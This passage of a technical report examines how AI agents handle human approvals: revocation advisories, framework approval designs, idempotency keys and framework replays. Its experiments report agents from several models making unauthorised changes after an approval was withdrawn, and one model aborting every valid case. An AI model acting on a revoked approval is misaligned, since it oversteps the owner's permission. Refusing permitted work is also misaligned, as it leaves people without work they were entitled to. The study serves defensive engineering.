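### Seventeen repaired flaws

To see whether real products make mistakes of this kind, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, the notices in which a vendor describes a flaw and its fix. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, and the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code have two each. They fall into these kinds:

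| What went wrong | Advisories |
|---|---|
| A script, a program's location, a folder link, a configuration entry or a policy changed after the approval | 5 |
| The product ran a different program or different arguments | 4 |
| The action applied to another folder or another machine | 4 |
| The approver's screen left out some of the arguments | 2 |
| The command ran with different environment settings | 1 |
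| The product installed a different version of a plugin | 1 |

In the last twelve, the approval never covered what the product did, whether or not anything changed afterward, so checking whether it was still live would not have helped.

A 2024 flaw in Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software, let users rebuild a job with a script whose approval had since been revoked. This is closer to the opening example, in which an owner withdraws an approval, than any of the five flaws in the first row. The closest of those five let a queued action run after the operator had tightened the policy.

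The collection does not show how common such flaws are. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories, but the rules exclude forged approvals and actions that ran without approval, and most of the cases come from one product.

The rule also would not have prevented all 17 automatically. In 14 cases, the vendor's fix checks something the rule requires every policy to check, such as the arguments. In the other three, which involve a script's contents, a program's location and a folder link, the rule helps only if whoever wrote the policy listed that fact as a premise.

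### How three frameworks match approvals to calls

Developers often build agents with a framework that handles the pause for approval. Santos-Grueiro examined how three of them connect an answer to a call:

| Framework and version | How the approval reaches the call |
|---|---|
| LangChain 1.4.4 | By position in a list |
| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 | One confirmation releases every pending action |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | By the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments |

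LangChain's approval component pauses once per turn and requires a list of answers in the same order as the calls. If a company's approval screen sorts the calls by risk and returns the answers in that order, an "approve" meant for an email could allow a deletion. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop*, version 1.4.6 and later offer a mode in which each call pauses separately and each answer includes that pause's identifier. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

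Another LangChain feature can override the reviewer. Developers may supply a function that determines which calls need review, and LangChain runs it again after the reviewer has answered. If the second run returns that no review is needed, the call runs even if the reviewer rejected it. Suppose the function requires review for payments above a limit in a settings file, and a $500 payment is waiting when an administrator raises the limit from $400 to $1,000. If the manager then denies the payment, it still goes through. LangChain warns developers that the function must return the same result both times, so it should depend only on the call and not on settings that can change.

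In OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, the user confirms or rejects all pending actions together. The sample program in OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* fails closed when it gets no input. But it shows only the first 100 characters of each action, after the model's summary if there is one, so the user can approve a long command without seeing all of it, as in the two advisories about missing arguments. Developers who copy the sample should make it print the whole action.

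In the versions examined, neither LangChain nor OpenHands rereads the approval policy or any outside facts when the tool runs. The OpenAI kit comes closer because each approval applies only to one call with one set of arguments, but its fingerprint does not cover outside facts, such as the ticket's version.

Users of the OpenAI kit can also approve a tool's future calls in advance. OpenAI's *人类在环*, the Chinese edition of the guide for the Python version, describes an "always approve" option for this. In the JavaScript version, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the decision lasts for the rest of the run, even if a developer saves the paused run and resumes it later. A manager who chooses this option for a payment tool approves amounts and payees that the model has not yet proposed. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to fail closed if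 the review times out or becomes unavailable.

### What agents do when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro tested whether an agent would detect a revocation on its own and stop, using five models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The first test used three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of an online shop. The agent had to change an address, return an item or cancel an order. Santos-Grueiro added a permission that the account's owner could revoke and a tool for looking up its status. In one condition, the owner revoked the permission just before the agent's first change. Without protection, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change in all twelve runs, and the benchmark's scorer gave each run full credit. Qwen, which rarely completed a task, did so once.

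The revocation came too late for the agents to see, so these results are weak evidence about their judgement. They do show that the scoring can't distinguish a permitted return from a forbidden one, because it compares only the final state of the shop's database, which is the same in both cases. When the revocation appeared in the answer to a status query, every model that saw it withheld the change.

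A larger study gave agents 18 tasks on services built for the purpose. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In the silent condition the agent heard nothing. In the notice condition a message about the change arrived with the result of the agent's preparation. In the status condition the agent had a tool for checking, but had to decide to use it. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which an unprotected agent completed its task with an unauthorised change:

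| Model | Silent | Notice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface refused some requests under its cybersecurity rules. The refusals clustered in certain tasks, so Fable's results are not directly comparable with the others.

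The silent column includes both violations that the agent could have foreseen and ones that it could not. In 22 of the 36 cases, the agent's tools could not reveal the change, so any agent that finished the task would break the rule. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the record. GPT still made 8 unauthorised changes in those cases, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13, while Fable made 6 in the 11 cases it answered.

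Notices worked well for the three stronger models. Qwen did worse, largely because in 12 of its 15 failures it sent the change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in 12 runs, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in none.

Even a clear warning does not make the model a dependable check. In a separate study, each agent was explicitly told that a record was no longer valid and had to proceed or abort. Qwen proceeded in 207 of 215 cases. GPT proceeded in only 4, but it also aborted all 54 cases in which nothing was wrong, asking for a recheck that the study did not allow.

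Across these studies, the protected path let no unauthorised change through. This follows from the design, because the receiving service and the program that judged the results applied the same rule, so any disagreement between them would have indicated a programming error. The result is evidence that the rule was implemented correctly, but it cannot show that the rule captures what owners want. If the policy omits a fact that matters to the owner, neither the service nor the judging program will check it.

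### After a refusal

Some agents whose actions were refused had a permitted way to continue. In the study with 18 tasks, each model had 42 protected runs in which it could recover, for instance by reading the new version of a record or waiting for a step to finish. GPT recovered in 30 of them, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. All 13 of Fable's failures were runs that Anthropic's interface had refused. In another 66 runs per model, the owner had withdrawn permission without offering an alternative, so the right response was to stop.

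Santos-Grueiro also had agents on OpenHands fix two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, and publish the result. The owner silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the release service checked only the state of the code, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. Their code always passed the tests, so a company that checked only whether the code worked would have missed the unauthorized releases. When the service also checked the approval, it refused production in all 12 runs. The agents then published to a separately approved staging site in 11 of them and stopped in the other.

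That recovery rate is high, but the release instructions had told the agents to use staging if they lost approval for production. The experiment shows that these models can follow a stated fallback after a refusal. It does not test whether they would find a legitimate fallback on their own, or whether they would try to get around the refusal if no fallback existed.

Refusals can also block harmless changes. In the tests with LangChain, the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field that the agent had never read blocked its change. Agents could also invalidate their own approvals. All five models proposed two changes to the same ticket in one turn, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the service refused the second. GPT, Gemma and Fable obtained a new approval and finished, Sonnet gave up after rereading the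 ticket, and Qwen grouped its calls again without completing the second change. A policy that listed only the relevant fields as premises would avoid the first problem. Approving both changes as a single action could avoid the second.

### What the proofs assume and what the check costs

Santos-Grueiro checked the rule with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In the model, other parties may revoke approvals or edit records at any point between the receiving service's operations. The main theorem is that every change in the service's log had a complete, valid justification when the service applied it. Another theorem is that a reservation works only once, only for its exact change, and only within the limit of τ + 2ε.

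These results depend on several assumptions:

- Every protected change goes through the receiving service, which checks and writes in one step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- The services that vouch for facts do so honestly and never reuse an identifier.
- For reservations, the clocks stay within the stated error.

The Lean proofs also show that some of these assumptions are necessary. An unauthorised change can occur if the service applies an earlier decision after a revocation, or if something writes to the record by another route. The proofs do not cover the Python programs used in the experiments, recovery after a crash, or how long the service must keep its list of used nonces. If the service deleted a nonce while its reservation was still valid, someone could reuse the reservation.

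The check adds little delay. The complete path, in which software checks the justification, obtains a reservation and uses it, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's program for selecting a justification, accounted for less than one millisecond of this on average. That smaller figure excludes the reservations and atomic writes, which the comparison system also used. A company that now makes its changes with no approval check would therefore add most of the roughly 50 milliseconds, which is still negligible next to the time a person takes to approve.

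Other designs solve part of the same problem. In September 2026, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit adopted a decision record under which the software checks and uses up a one-time approval for an exact action in a single step. According to Santos-Grueiro, this design leaves the application to check facts outside the approval. CONTINUITY, a design by Zheng and Yang, rechecks for revocation at the moment of the write, which a reservation cannot do. But in Santos-Grueiro's tests, it allowed a permit for version 7 of a ticket to be used to change version 8.

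The evidence for CommitGate comes mainly from its author. Shu, who proposes a competing design, reports an invalid-commit rate of 44.5% for a reimplementation of the approach, but Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and receiving service. When an action has one approver and one relevant record, a one-time approval gives most of the benefit if it names the record's version and the receiving service checks it while writing. Choosing among several justifications becomes useful when more than one person can authorise the same action, or when the facts behind an approval come from several services.

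## Idempotency keys in payment interfaces: Stripe and the IETF draft

Even if a receiving service checks an approval at the moment it moves the money, its reply can still be lost. The boundary can then safely resend the transfer only if the service recognises the idempotency key. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, publishes detailed rules for these keys, and a proposed internet standard draws on them.

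### How Stripe handles a repeated request

The client, here the boundary, makes up the key and sends it in a header called `Idempotency-Key`. If the bank in the $500 example had an interface like Stripe's, the request might look like this, with the amount in cents:

```
POST /transfers
Idempotency-Key: b7c1f0e2-5d0a-4f3e-9a61-2c8e7d4b9f10

amount=50000&currency=usd&payee=supplier_12
```

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a key can have up to 255 characters and should be a long random string, such as the UUID above. It should not contain email addresses or other personal data. Adyen's *API idempotency* limits keys to 64 characters, which is enough for a 36-character UUID.

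Most of Stripe's functions belong to the older version of its interface, API v1. When a request with a key arrives there, the server takes these steps:

1. It looks up the key.
2. If the key is new, it runs the operation, saves the status code and body of the response, and returns them.
3. If the key exists but the parameters differ from the original ones, it returns an error.
4. If the first request with this key is still running, it returns status code 409, which means "conflict".
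5. Otherwise, it returns the saved response and adds the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`.

Stripe saves errors as well as successes, but only once the operation has begun. The right reaction therefore depends on when the error occurred, as Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains:

| What the client gets | Does Stripe save it? | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| An error before the operation begins, such as an invalid parameter or too many requests | No | Fix the cause and retry, with a new key if the parameters change |
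| 409, because the first request is still running | No | Wait, then retry with the same key |
| 400, after the operation has begun | Yes | Expect the same error from every repeat |
| 500, a fault on Stripe's side | Yes | Find out what happened before starting another operation |
| No reply | Unknown | Retry with the same key within 24 hours |

The 500 error is the hardest to handle, because the operation may have moved the money before the fault. Stripe tries to repair such operations afterwards, but it doesn't change the saved response, so every repeat returns an error for a payment that may have succeeded. Stripe reports anything it creates during the repair through a webhook, a message to an address the client has registered. It advises clients to include their own identifier in the original request so they can match the message to their records. The boundary should report such a payment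 to the agent as "outcome unknown", because reporting it as "failed" could lead the model to pay again.

The newer API v2 treats failures differently, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*:

| | API v1 | API v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that use a key | POST | POST and DELETE |
| How long the key works | At least 24 hours | 30 days |
| Repeat after a success | Returns the saved response | Changes nothing and returns an updated response |
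| Repeat after a failure | Returns the saved error | Runs the failed work again and returns the new response |

With API v2, retrying a failed request can therefore make the payment weeks after the manager approved it, unless the boundary checks before each retry that the approval hasn't expired.

If a client sends no key, API v2 generates one. Each request presumably gets a different key, so the generated keys would not help a client that repeats a request itself.

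### The IETF draft

In *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose a common definition of the header. Their text is still a draft but, unlike Schrock's approval protocol, it belongs to an IETF working group. The previous version, by Jena and Dalal (2025), expired on 18 April 2026, and there was no current version until version 8 appeared on 22 October 2026. Version 8 expires on 25 April 2027.

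The draft recommends a different status code for each of three errors:

| Situation | Status code | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| The service requires a key and the request has none | 400 | Adds a key |
| The key arrives again with different content | 422 | Corrects the request |
| The first request with this key is still running | 409 | Waits and repeats the request unchanged |

To detect whether a repeat request has different content, the server can store a fingerprint of the first request, such as a hash of the whole body or of selected fields. If the bank hashed only the payee and the currency, a repeat with the amount changed from $500 to $5,000 would get the saved response for the $500 payment, and the client might believe it had paid $5,000.

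Under the draft, a repeat that arrives after the first request has finished should get a response "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent". This wording is new in version 8 and still under discussion. It seems to allow either a saved response or an updated one. The draft requires each service to publish its rules for keys, including when they expire, but does not set a lifetime itself.

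Jena and colleagues also warn about keys that are easy to guess. If the bank looked up keys without checking who sent them, an attacker could try "7041" and receive another company's transaction details. The server should combine the key with something that identifies the client. This also prevents accidental collisions between companies that number their payments the same way.

A client can't assume that an unfamiliar service supports the header. A service that doesn't support it may ignore it and pay twice. Some services offer the same mechanism in a different form. PayPal uses a header called `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square takes the key in the body of the request. The boundary therefore needs a record of whether each service accepts a key and, if so, how.

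### The server's algorithm

Suppose for now that the supplier has an account at the same bank, so that one database holds both balances and the keys. The bank can then process the request like this:

```
fingerprint = hash(request body)

begin transaction

insert (client, key, fingerprint) into requests
    -- the database allows each pair (client, key) only once

if the pair already exists:
    cancel transaction
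    earlier = read requests for (client, key)
    if earlier.fingerprint != fingerprint: return 422
    return earlier.response

if balance is below $500:
    response = "refused, insufficient funds"
else:
    subtract $500 from the company
    add $500 to the supplier
    response = "paid, transaction 88213"

save response with (client, key)
commit transaction
return response
```

A database transaction is a group of writes that take effect together or not at all, so the bank can never store only the payment or only the key. The uniqueness constraint, which allows each pair only once, handles copies that arrive together. In common databases, the second insertion waits until the first transaction ends. If the first transaction commits, the second insertion conflicts with the existing pair. If the first fails, the second goes ahead.

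The $500 transfer can meet four kinds of trouble:

| What happens | What the database holds | What the repeat does | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gets lost | Key, payment and response | Gets the saved response | $500 |
| The bank's server crashes before the commit | Nothing | Makes the payment | $500 |
| The server crashes after the commit but before replying | Key, payment and response | Gets the saved response | $500 |
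| Two copies arrive together | The first copy's writes, not yet committed | Waits, then gets the saved response | $500 |

Removing either feature breaks one of these cases. If the bank made the payment first and stored the key in a second transaction, a crash between the two would leave a payment without a key, and the repeat would bring the total to $1,000. If the bank stored the key first, the crash would leave a key without a payment, so the repeat would find the key and the supplier would get nothing. If the bank looked up the key before inserting it and had no uniqueness constraint, the lookups for two simultaneous copies of the request could both find no key, and the bank would pay twice.

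This version never returns 409, because the second copy waits. A bank that prefers a quick answer can limit the wait to one second and then return 409. The bank could instead commit a record marked "in progress" before starting the payment. But a crash would leave that record behind, and every repeat would get 409 until someone found out whether the money had moved.

The algorithm also saves refusals. If a payment is refused on Monday because the company has too little money, repeating the request on Tuesday returns the same refusal, even if the balance has recovered. A new attempt needs a new key, and it also needs a new approval because the manager's approval covers the old key. Asking again is reasonable, since a day later the manager may prefer to pay from another account.

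### Where the guarantee ends

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only while the receiving service stores the key. Nuvei keeps the saved response for fifteen minutes (*Idempotency support*), and Lead Bank accepts a key for 48 hours. After that, the service can treat a repeated request with the same key as a new payment.

Under the retry schedule from the Step Functions example, the eight retries come 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 minutes after the first attempt. If every request reached a service with a fifteen-minute limit but every reply was lost, the last four retries would each make a new payment. The supplier would then receive five payments totaling $2,500.

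The boundary should therefore store the time of the first attempt with the key and stop retrying before the key expires. Stripe tells clients that still have no answer after 24 hours not to retry with either the old key or a new one. Instead, they should look up the payment, check the request log and webhook messages, and contact Stripe support if the outcome is still unclear.

Using a new key for each attempt removes the protection, and this can happen by accident, as with the call numbers in Birrell and Nelson's system. Stripe's client libraries can generate a key and reuse it for retries within one call, but if the boundary catches the final error and calls the library again, the second call gets a new key. Stripe tells developers to store their own key if they retry across separate calls or after a restart. Agent frameworks that rerun a step and models that request the same action again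 cause the same problem at a higher level.

The opposite mistake is to give two intended payments the same key. Stripe suggests deriving keys from an identifier such as a shopping cart number, which stops a customer who clicks twice from paying twice. For the $500 invoice, that would be the invoice number. Suppose, though, that the company agrees to pay an invoice in two instalments of $500. The second request has the same key and the same parameters, so the service returns the saved response from the first. The boundary reports a success, but the supplier receives only half the money. If the instalments had different amounts, the service would return an error and somebody would notice.

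Hashing the action's details to make the key causes the same problem, because the two instalments have identical details. It is better to base the key on the approval request's number, since each instalment has its own request, which all attempts at that instalment share. The boundary should also check for the `Idempotent-Replayed` header. If the response to an apparent first attempt includes it, two payments probably share a key.

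Finally, the transaction covers only the bank's own database. If the supplier uses another bank, the first bank has to send that bank an instruction, and cancelling the transaction doesn't recall a message already sent. The usual solution is an outbox, a list of outgoing messages in the same database as the accounts. The bank adds the instruction to the outbox in the same transaction that debits the company, and a separate program keeps sending it until the other bank confirms. Since that program may send the instruction twice, the instruction needs its own identifier so that the second bank can recognise a repeat. Every system the payment passes through needs to check for duplicates in this way.

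### When the key store is unreachable

The algorithm above stores the keys and the accounts in the same database, so an outage makes both unavailable. If a service stores its keys separately, they can become unavailable while the accounts still work, and its operators must decide whether to make payments without checking for repeats.

A payment service that cannot reach its key store should refuse payment requests, because repeats are unusually common during an outage. The fault that cuts off the key store may well delay or drop replies too, and clients try again when they get no reply. If the service kept paying, it would have no protection against repeats just when it received the most of them. Refusing does delay every supplier, even though most requests are not repeats.

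An empty key store is more dangerous than an unreachable one, because its lookups don't fail and so don't cause the service to fail closed. If a store that keeps its data only in memory restarts, every lookup returns "not found", and the service treats each repeat as a first request. The service needs a store that survives a restart, or a way to recognise that the store is new and refuse payments until it has restored the keys.

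The same applies to the boundary's own records. If the boundary cannot store the key before the first attempt, it should not send the transfer, because after a crash it would have no record of the key it had used. If it has already sent the transfer and cannot read the key, it should wait rather than make a new one. Waiting does little harm here, since either the money has already moved or the supplier gets it later. A boundary that derives the key from the approval request's number can recompute it, but also needs the time of the first attempt to check whether the key is still valid.

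Some actions, such as setting a web page's description, can go ahead without the key store because repeating them is harmless. The company should list these actions in advance and leave out any that could overwrite a newer edit when repeated.

### What the Agentic Commerce Protocol requires

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) lets an agent buy something on a user's behalf. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* says that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built this open standard, and that the latest specification is dated 17 April 2026. In the original use, a customer clicks "Buy" in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT sends the merchant's server a request to complete the checkout. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* says that in March 2026 OpenAI narrowed ACP's scope in ChatGPT to focus on product discovery.

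The rules on keys have become stricter. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* listed the key as optional for a version from January 2026. *Go SDK for the Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2026), a library that the payment company SumUp generated from the April specification, requires a key on requests that change a checkout or cart or set up a delegated payment, except at particular endpoints. It has separate error codes for a missing key, a key reused with different parameters and a request still in progress.

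Signatures remain optional in SumUp's library, though it has an error code for merchants who require them. OpenAI and Checkout.com go further. In OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, which still shows the protocol's September 2025 version, ChatGPT sends a key, a signature and a timestamp with every call, and OpenAI tells merchants to verify the signatures. Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* requires an HMAC signature and a timestamp for creating payment tokens. For order updates sent from the merchant to ChatGPT, the Agentic Commerce Protocol itself requires an HMAC signature. Its *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* specifies status code 401 for an invalid signature.

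A merchant who wants to fail closed should require signatures even where the protocol does not. In an unsigned request, the only proof of the sender is the access token, which has the same weakness as Slack's old fixed token.

OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* requires merchants to test their handling of idempotency keys before going live. The merchant has to repeat the requests that create and complete a checkout, and show that the same key returns the same result. If the same key arrives with different parameters, the server must return 409 with the code `idempotency_conflict`. The IETF draft recommends 422 for that situation and reserves 409 for a request that is still running. A client written for the draft would therefore take OpenAI's 409 to mean that the first request is still running, and could repeat a request that will never succeed, so ACP clients have to check the error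 code as well as the HTTP status.

OpenAI describes the signature as covering the request body, but the idempotency key is sent in a header. If the signature covers only the body, someone who copied a signed request and its access token could resend the body with a new key, and the signature would still verify. Two other rules limit the damage. In the December 2025 version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout*, a server returns 409 if the checkout is already complete. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the delegated payment can be used only once, and the protocol ties it to one merchant, one checkout, a maximum amount and an expiry time. These rules would also block a retry from a client that had lost its original key and used a new one.

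But the amount is a maximum, so the permission does not fix the price as the manager's approval does in the $500 example. If the limit is high, a merchant could charge more than the customer expected. The lifetime of a key also seems unsettled. xpay's *ACP*, a page from a company that contributes to the protocol, lists guidance on this as an open issue. Until there is a common rule, a client has to ask each merchant how long retries are safe.

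### Services that accept no key

Ordinary mail servers and command shells do not accept idempotency keys. If the agent sends an email or runs a command and the reply is lost, the boundary must check whether the action took effect, get a person's approval before retrying, or leave the uncertain case to a person and never retry.

Searching works best if the boundary attached a local identifier to the action beforehand. Stripe advises this for payments, and it also works for email. The boundary can put the approval request's number in the message's headers and, if it gets no confirmation, search the sent mail for that number. A match shows that the email was sent. If the search finds nothing, the boundary should wait and search again before it treats the email as unsent.

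The boundary can often tell whether a shell command ran by looking for its result. For example, after a command to delete a file, the boundary can check whether the file is still there. If a command leaves no distinctive trace, a script can create a marker file named after the approval request. The order matters, as it does when the boundary marks an approval as used. If running the command twice would do harm, the script should create the marker before running the command.

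When the search is inconclusive, the boundary can send the approver a new request. The request has to include what the search found and a warning that the first attempt may have worked. If it only repeated the original description, a manager who approved the action ten minutes earlier might assume the approval had not registered and approve the action again.

The third option is at-most-once delivery. The boundary records the start of each action before sending it, and lists any action without a confirmed result. The company has to assign someone to investigate the listed actions.

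The choice depends on which mistake costs more:

| Action | Cost of a repeat | If the reply goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Email a reminder to a customer | A minor annoyance | Search, then send again |
| Email a bank an instruction to pay | A second payment | Search, then ask a person |
| Delete a named file | Usually none | Check that nobody has created a new file with the same name, then run again |
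| Run a script that charges every customer | Many second payments | Never repeat automatically |

The last action is a poor fit for an agent in this form. If the script charged each customer through a payment service, with a separate idempotency key for each charge, the boundary could rerun the script after a crash while the keys were still valid, and the script would charge only the customers the first run had missed.

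## Actions repeated when a framework resumes or retries: LangGraph and "Stop Means Stop"

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate $500 transfer only if every attempt uses the same key. The boundary can ensure this for its own retries, but the framework that runs the agent may also repeat a step when it resumes after an approval or recovers from a crash. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as a graph of steps called nodes, repeats steps in both cases.

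### How LangGraph pauses and resumes

A node asks for approval by calling a function named `interrupt()`. According to LangChain, the pause and the return work like this:

1. `interrupt()` raises a special exception, which stops the node's code at that line.
2. LangGraph catches the exception, saves the graph's state and passes the question to the calling program.
3. The graph waits, with no time limit, until the program sends an answer and the `thread_id` that identifies the saved state.
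4. LangGraph runs the node again from its first line.
5. When the code reaches `interrupt()` a second time, the function returns the answer and the node continues.

An approval can fail open if a developer wraps `interrupt()` in a catch-all error handler. The handler catches the exception that `interrupt()` raises, so LangGraph never pauses. A payment placed after the handler could then run even though no one has seen the approval question.

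The fourth step repeats work. Suppose a node tells the supplier that the invoice is being processed, then asks the manager, then pays:

```
def pay_invoice(state):
    send_email(supplier, "We are processing your invoice")
    answer = interrupt("Pay $500 to supplier_12?")
    if answer == "approve":
        pay(supplier_12, 500)
```

| Pass | Email | `interrupt()` | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sent | Pauses the run | Not reached |
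| Second, after the manager approves | Sent again | Returns "approve" | Made |

The supplier gets two emails and one payment. A denial also produces a second email, because the node has to run again to receive the denial.

Each further pause adds another email. If the node keeps asking until it recognises the answer, a manager who types "ok" twice before typing "approve" triggers four emails. LangChain advises against such loops. Since version 1.2.12, developers can instead specify the answer's format, and LangGraph rejects answers that don't match. This works only if they define the format with a Python type, because LangGraph passes a plain JSON Schema to the interface without checking answers against it.

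### Moving, separating or labelling the effect

The simplest fix is to move the email below `interrupt()`, so the first pass never reaches it. This works when the message can wait for the manager, but not when an action has to come first, such as reserving stock before asking whether to buy it.

Such an action can go in its own node. LangGraph saves the state when a node finishes, and after a pause it restarts only the node that paused. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval node and one to three separate nodes that had an effect. The approval node ran again in all 1,000, but each completed effect happened exactly once.

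Developers who want to keep everything in one node can wrap the code that sends the email in a "task", as LangChain's *Durable execution* explains. When the node runs again, LangGraph returns the task's saved result without rerunning the task. If a node calls a smaller graph that pauses, both the outer node and the paused inner node restart, so each may need this protection.

A developer complained in the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* that splitting nodes felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer had found an internal flag that is false on the first pass and true on resuming. Sending the email only when the flag is false would prevent a duplicate on resuming, but it could also lose the email, because the flag also turns true when LangGraph retries a failed node. If the first attempt failed before sending the email, the retry would skip it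 and the supplier would never receive it.

Moving or separating the effect doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if the program crashes after paying the supplier but before the node finishes. LangGraph has no record of the payment, so a retry pays again. Preventing this requires an idempotency key or, if the service doesn't accept one, a lookup before the retry to check whether the payment was already made.

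How much LangGraph repeats after a crash depends on a setting with three values:

| Setting | When LangGraph saves progress | Risk in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| `exit` | When the run ends or pauses | Loses everything since the run last started or resumed |
| `async` | While the next step runs | May lose the latest step |
| `sync` | Before the next step starts | Should lose only the unfinished step |

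Khan reported to LangChain that even with `sync`, LangGraph saved a step's results and the next checkpoint in no guaranteed order. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated a completed step and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated effect, and three proposed fixes were pending when Khan wrote.

Creating an approval request is also an action that can be repeated. If a node creates request 7041 and then pauses, it runs again when the graph resumes and creates request 7042, which changes any key based on the request number. LangChain recommends submitting the request and saving its number in one node, then pausing in the next. When the graph resumes, the second node looks up the request in the approval system and pauses again if it is still open. It treats the answer that resumed the graph only as a sign that the operator came back.

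### Recording each completed action

Temporal, a platform for workflows that may run for days, avoids most of this repetition. Developers who use it write two kinds of code. Workflow code determines the next step, and must produce the same steps whenever it runs again. Activities carry out actions outside the program, such as sending the email or making the payment.

Temporal stores the result of each activity in an event history. After a crash, a worker (a program that runs this code) replays the workflow from the beginning. When the workflow calls an activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the stored result, so the email does not go out again. Khan shut down the worker during an approval wait and forced a full replay, and the effect before the wait happened only once. Mistral AI documents the same behaviour for its own workflow platform.

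A gap remains between the effect and the record. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that completes an activity and crashes just before reporting it. For the $500 payment, with a one-minute limit on the activity, that might look like this:

| Time | What happens | Result in the event history |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Worker A starts the payment | None |
| 10:00:01 | The bank moves $500 | None |
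| 10:00:02 | Worker A crashes before reporting | None |
| 10:01:00 | The limit runs out and Temporal schedules a retry | None |
| 10:01:01 | Worker B pays another $500 and reports it | One completed payment |

Temporal guarantees that the workflow will observe the activity as completed exactly once, and here it does. The supplier has still received $1,000.

Temporal can't detect that a worker has crashed, so it relies on the time limit. If the limit is too short, the payment can be repeated even without a crash, because worker A may still be paying when worker B starts. Khan confirmed that an activity can take effect after its limit has expired.

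Recording the payment first would replace one mistake with another, as happens when the boundary marks an approval as used. According to UT Austin's *130 web service coordination slides*, no transaction can cover both the outside service and the program's own records. A developer can tell Temporal to try the payment only once, which prevents a second payment but leaves the outcome of the first unknown. Otherwise, the payment needs a key. If a service doesn't accept keys, the program can use a searchable marker, as it can for emails. In UT Austin's example, the program writes `task:issue-412@92f3a10` into a proposed code change on GitHub and searches for it after a restart.

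If one Temporal activity pays the supplier and then fails to write a receipt to a file, retrying the activity repeats the payment. Temporal recommends making each step a separate activity, although this lengthens the event history. Developers who already use LangGraph may be able to combine it with Temporal through the *LangGraph integration*, a pre-release Temporal plugin that can run LangGraph nodes as Temporal activities.

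### A key that survives the repeat

A developer might add a key to the payment and still pay twice:

```
# A different key on every pass
key = random_uuid()

# The same key on every pass
key = hash(thread_id + "/pay_invoice/" + call_id)
```

With the first version, workers A and B send different keys, so the bank makes two payments. A random key works only if an earlier step generates and saves it. Temporal's workflow code can do this with a function that returns the same random value on every replay.

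The second version combines three identifiers. The thread separates this run from other runs, the step's name separates the payment from the email, and the call's identifier separates two payments that the model requests in the same step. Without the slashes, "run 1, step 12" and "run 11, step 2" would both become "112".

LangGraph gives each node several identifiers, listed in LangChain's *ExecutionInfo*, and some of them change when a node runs again:

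| Value | Does it stay the same? | Use it in the key? |
|---|---|---|
| `thread_id` | Yes, because resuming requires the same one | Yes |
| Identifier of the model's tool call | Yes, if an earlier step saved the call | Yes |
| `run_id` | It may change on resuming | No |
| `node_attempt` | No, it rises with each retry | No |

The entry for `run_id` is based on *LangGraph设计与实现*, a Chinese developer text that describes it as the identifier of a single invocation. Resuming invokes the graph again. The call's identifier is safe only if the model proposed the call in an earlier node. If the same node queries the model and then makes the payment, rerunning the node queries the model again and may produce a new identifier or even a different amount.

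In Temporal, the recommended key combines the workflow's Run ID and the Activity ID, which stay the same across retries. However, a developer on Temporal's forum, in *Is a system generated activity id suitable to use as an idempotency*, noticed that a run may reuse an Activity ID, so developers who choose their own IDs should never repeat one. Restarting the whole workflow also changes the Run ID, so the bank pays again. For an approved payment, the approval request's number is therefore still the better key, as long as an earlier step created the request.

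### What Khan tested

Khan, an independent researcher in London, wanted to know whether pausing, cancelling or timing out an agent actually stops its actions. He wrote small test programs for six agent frameworks and left out the language model, since the question concerned the frameworks. Each action added a line to a log, so he could see when it happened and how often. Before running a test, he fixed what would count as a failure:

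- **Resuming:** a step acts, asks for approval and receives it. The test fails if the action happens twice.
- **Cancellation:** the program cancels a run while a tool is working. The test fails if the action takes effect after the program has learned of the cancellation.
- **Timeout:** a deadline passes while a tool is working. The test fails if the action takes effect after the program has received the timeout error.

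| Framework and version | Action doubled on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
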